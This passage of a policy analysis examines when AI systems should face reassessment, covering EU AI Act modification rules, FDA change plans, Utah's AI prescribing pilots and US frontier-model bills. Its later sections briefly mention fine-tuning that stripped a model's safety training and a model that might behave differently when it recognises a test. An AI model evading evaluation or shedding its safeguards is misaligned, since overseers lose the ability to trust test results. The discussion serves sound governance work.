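A regulator can review a system on a fixed date or after an event, such as an update, a new tool, a new group of users or an accident. Scheduled reviews don't depend on the developer's honesty, but a harmful update in February may go unexamined until the next January. Events can prompt a review much sooner if the developer notices the change and reports it.

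The EU's AI Act relies mostly on events to trigger reassessment. When someone makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system already on the market, the law treats the result as a new system. It then needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the high-risk requirements. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation research centre CERRE, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes the change takes on the provider's duties but does not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow test, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

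In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a program that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, those changes are probably substantial. CERRE finds it much harder to classify smaller changes, such as using the program for every vacancy, retraining it on the past year's applications, or replacing its underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

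Changing a setting can matter even if the model stays the same. Suppose 60% of men and 54% of women score above 50, while 20% of men and 14% of women score above 80. If the retailer raises its cutoff from 50 to 80, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls from 0.90 to 0.70, which is below the American warning level of 0.80.

An update to one system can also make another less reliable. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its program as planned, the change is probably not substantial, but the alarms may still become less reliable because the second vendor tested them with the old estimates. A rule that covers only changes to a system itself would not apply to the second program, so its vendor should also have to recheck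 it after a change to any system that supplies its data.

The main objection to update triggers is that developers update software constantly. If every update required a new assessment, some developers would postpone improvements, including safety fixes. CERRE therefore wants to exempt routine updates, but suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Suppose the hiring program's selection ratio starts at 0.90 and each update lowers it by 0.01. No single update looks important, but after 11 the ratio is 0.79. A developer can catch this by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed version instead of the one it replaces.

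For general-purpose systems, it is harder to define which new tools and uses should trigger a review. Under the EU's rule, a company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a broader task, without anyone choosing that use. CERRE notes that the rule fits this case badly because general-purpose systems have no original assessment of a specific purpose to compare the new use with. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn that developers sometimes reuse safeguards suited to low-risk uses in high-risk ones. Access to a payment account or medical records could itself prompt a review, whatever purpose the developer declared.

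Under a separate EU rule, a company that significantly changes another developer's general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Very few companies would use that much computing power to modify a model.

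Small modifications can be dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 training examples, for less than 20 cents. A threshold based on the amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to apply, but it needs to be paired with a rule that covers any change that weakens the model's safeguards.

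### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer usually needs a new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

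For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a set of scans that the developers have never used. If it found only 90%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

Agreeing on the pass mark before testing, like setting a non-inferiority margin before a trial, means the developer doesn't yet have a disappointing result to defend. But a developer might keep retraining until a version passes by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the developer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require someone other than the developer to hold the test data.

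The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the assessment. A provider might describe almost any future update as planned. The FDA can refuse a vague plan, but for most uses on the EU's high-risk list the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody else has to approve the plan before the updates begin.

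Advance approval works best for a narrow product with predictable changes. The maker of the tumour program can describe what retraining for a new scanner should achieve, but a vendor that plans to switch to the next generation of a general-purpose model cannot describe abilities that nobody has measured yet.

### Classifications that expire

When a classification has an expiry date, delay hurts the developer, because a system that nobody reviews in time loses its permission or its lighter tier. Under an open-ended classification, the system would keep them. Utah's agreements for its AI pilots last 12 months. The AI Act limits certificates from outside assessors to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses. A typical hiring program has no such certificate to renew, because its own vendor assesses it.

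Saparning (2026) goes further in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposing a digital certificate for each use of an AI system in a particular country and field. The certificate would expire on a set date, and the issuer could revoke it sooner after a serious incident or a loss of performance. Hospitals and insurers could check it automatically. To get one, a system would need a high enough score on each of five measures: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. This rule makes sense only if 100 means the least harm on the risk and third-party scales. Requiring a high enough score on every measure would stop a developer from offsetting poor human control with excellent records, but the rule's accuracy depends on how well a number can capture subjects such as alignment.

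Yearly renewals would also turn the 270 or so officials needed to review 20,000 systems once into a permanent staff. Certificates that last longer would reduce the workload but leave more time for systems to outgrow their tier. At the 5% yearly rate used earlier, about 19% of low-risk systems would have done so after four years. A regulator could set shorter renewal periods for products that change often and longer ones for stable products, or require yearly test results for every system and examine a random sample in depth.

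### Moving up on suspicion and down on evidence

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A lack of reported harm should not be enough to return the model to a lighter tier, since harm may go unnoticed or take years to appear. A credible warning should be enough to move a system to closer oversight, but the system should have to pass a suitable test before it moves to lighter oversight.

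A rule that moves systems up after a warning but down only after a test can overload the upper tier, as required studies overloaded the EU's black-triangle list. Suppose warnings move 10% of the lower tier up each year, and tests move 5% of the upper tier down. The upper tier would eventually hold two-thirds of all systems, the point at which equal numbers move up and down. If tests moved 40% of the upper tier down each year, its share would settle at one-fifth. The remedy is to fund the tests and set a deadline for them whenever a warning moves a system up. Letting the stricter classification lapse without a test would reward a developer for delaying the test.

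The developer should also know in advance how much evidence it needs. Utah has set numbers for this.

### How many clean cases are enough in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system serves adults without severe acne and chooses from preapproved creams and other topical treatments, using photographs of the face and the patient's answers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

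A short calculation, known as the rule of three, gives the most that a clean record at each stage could prove. Suppose every patient has the same chance, *p*, of receiving a faulty prescription. The chance of no faults in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

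*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a fault | Highest fault rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if the first stage turned up no faults, the true rate could therefore still be 30 faulty prescriptions per 1,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable if the worst result is irritated skin, but it would be far too high if the fault were missing a skin cancer or giving a pregnant patient a drug that could harm the fetus. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 within the pilot's 12 months, physicians would have to review about 577 cases a week and find no faults.

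A perfect first stage is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. Some disagreements would be matters of taste, such as which cream to prescribe. But if four of the first 100 prescriptions were faulty, the upper bound on the fault rate would be about 9%, compared with 3% if none were. The number of patients is therefore a poor criterion for promotion unless the rules also limit the number and kind of faults allowed.

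The calculation assumes that the physician notices every fault. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can miss inaccurate outputs. If the physician catches only half of the faulty prescriptions, 100 clean reviews provide about as much evidence as 50 would with perfect detection, and the bound rises to 6%. Some faults also appear only later, when a patient reacts to the treatment.

Overall results can also hide problems in a small group. If only five of the first 100 patients have a particular skin condition and the system treats all five correctly, its fault rate for that condition could still be as high as 45%. An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, addresses this problem. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs.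 If the physician found no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 1.2% for each class. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes a review of the first 250 patients overall, and later of the next 1,000. That would provide much less evidence about rarely prescribed drugs.

### Whether an update restarts the count

If Nolla replaced its model after 500 patients, those patients would have tested a model no longer in use. Restarting the count with each new model is the safest rule, but a company with 100 new patients a month and a new model every month would never leave the first stage. A company might also keep an inferior model to avoid restarting the count.

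Nolla could preserve most of the evidence by running the new model on the earlier patients' records. If the new model chose the same treatment for all 500, and physicians had found no fault with those treatments, those cases would also count as fault-free for the new model. If it chose differently for 20 patients, a physician would have to review only those 20. This works only if the developers did not use the 500 cases to build the update and new patients resemble the old ones.

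Testing a new model on old records suits Nolla's system because the photographs and answers stay the same whichever model reads them. Old records are less useful for an agent that books appointments or negotiates with suppliers, because a different first step by the agent would lead to a different reply from the other party. Such an agent would need a new trial period or a realistic simulation.

A sensible rule would let a product keep its stage if an update changed none of the earlier decisions. If it changed a few, the product could return to daily review for a while. A new underlying model, a new kind of drug or a new group of patients would restart the count. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its approved proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment,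 so adding a service would need the state's consent. A new model might also need consent, depending on how precisely the proposal describes the software.

### Random checks after promotion

Random checks can reveal whether a product that has moved to a lighter tier still belongs there. Doctronic's pilot keeps checking about 10% of renewals after the initial review, according to Dinsmore. Such checks have to continue for as long as the product stays in the tier because they are meant to detect change, unlike the one-off sample of a lower tier discussed earlier.

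Suppose a system treats 200 patients a week, physicians review 20 of them at random, and an update raises the rate of faulty prescriptions to 2%. On average, physicians would need to review 50 patients to find the first fault, which would take two and a half weeks. By then, about 10 patients would have received a faulty prescription. Reviewing half of the patients would cut the delay to half a week and the number of faulty prescriptions to about two. A regulator could therefore require more checks for a few weeks after each update and fewer when nothing has changed.

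A fixed percentage is a crude way to set the sample size. If a service checks 10% of its 3,000 prescriptions and finds no faults, those 300 reviews are enough to rule out a fault rate above 1%. For a service with 300,000 prescriptions, 10% is 30,000 reviews, which would rule out a rate above 0.01% if they also found no faults. The larger service should do more checks, because a 1% fault rate would affect 3,000 of its patients instead of 30, but it may not need a hundred times as many.

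Physicians who review hundreds of correct prescriptions may also stop paying attention. Airports address this problem with software that occasionally inserts the image of a fake weapon into an X-ray to test the screener. Utah could test its reviewers with prescriptions that contain a known fault, provided that none could reach a patient. It would then know what share of faults the reviewers catch and could correct the rule-of-three calculation accordingly.

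### Who classifies and who can overrule

Under the AI Act, the provider classifies its own system, and national authorities can overrule it. Utah requires an agreement before a pilot starts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign. The office audits each pilot and can end an agreement at any time, according to its *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

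The people with the most relevant expertise may still have no say in the decision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot, which had started without their input. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects and drug interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, pointed to the full physician review in the first phase. That review answers the objection only for the first phase, and the board was most concerned about renewals without a physician's assessment, which begin in the later phases.

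Doctors also have an interest in protecting work that only they are allowed to do, which is a reason not to give the board a veto. Utah could instead require a published opinion from the board before each stage begins, and a written reply from the state if it goes ahead against the board's advice. Nolla did work with the board before launching.

The person who reviews prescriptions should ideally have no stake in the result, but Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees its pilot. The agreement also allows state-vetted outside auditors to validate the results using records without patients' names. Their findings would be a better basis for moving the system to lighter oversight than the company's own.

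A state's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, it may also need the FDA's authorisation.

### Proposals for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, still choose the tests, the tier and most of the safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to change this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

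The waiting period would give evaluators time to test a model before it speeds up further development. If they ran 1,000 suitable tasks a day for 90 days and saw no dangerous act, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 30,000 for tasks of that kind. They would learn much less about situations the tests did not include, and much less overall if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The rule's effect also depends on how "much stronger" is defined. A developer could avoid the wait by building five slightly stronger models in a row, just as a vendor can avoid reassessment through small updates. Comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait would prevent this.

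David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and testing staff more easily than a new competitor can, and its experts may help write the tests. But a delay on much stronger models would first affect the leading developers, including Anthropic. The charge would be more convincing if the plan imposed the same fixed costs on small developers.

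*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
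| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028.

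### Models used only inside a company

A rule that applies at release can miss a model that its developer uses but never sells. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An internal model can write the company's software, run experiments and help train its successor. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come too late to prevent a harmful act during internal use, although the bill's power to block dangerous models might help.

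Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. CERRE explains that the AI Act generally exempts a company that modifies a general-purpose model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. But the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a developer could describe much of its internal work that way. California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

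Amodei's waiting period would apply to internal use, because it would begin before the new model helped build another. A broader rule could require a review before a model is first allowed to change the company's code, run experiments unsupervised or use large amounts of computing power. The company would know when it gave that permission, even if it could not say exactly how capable the model was. Outsiders would find this harder to check, which is the best argument for placing evaluators inside the company.

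In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer instead of each model. The law would cover companies above a certain size, measured for example by their yearly spending on AI research and development. A regulator could then examine a company's security, testing and internal use of AI together, without first deciding which model had crossed a threshold. A company also could not escape the law by splitting one large advance into several small models.

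The disadvantage is that a small company may build a dangerous model cheaply, particularly as training methods improve. SB 53 combines the two approaches by covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserving its strictest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies some paperwork but leaves a dangerous low-cost model outside the strictest tier, so regulators would still need the power to add a developer to that tier based on what its model can do.
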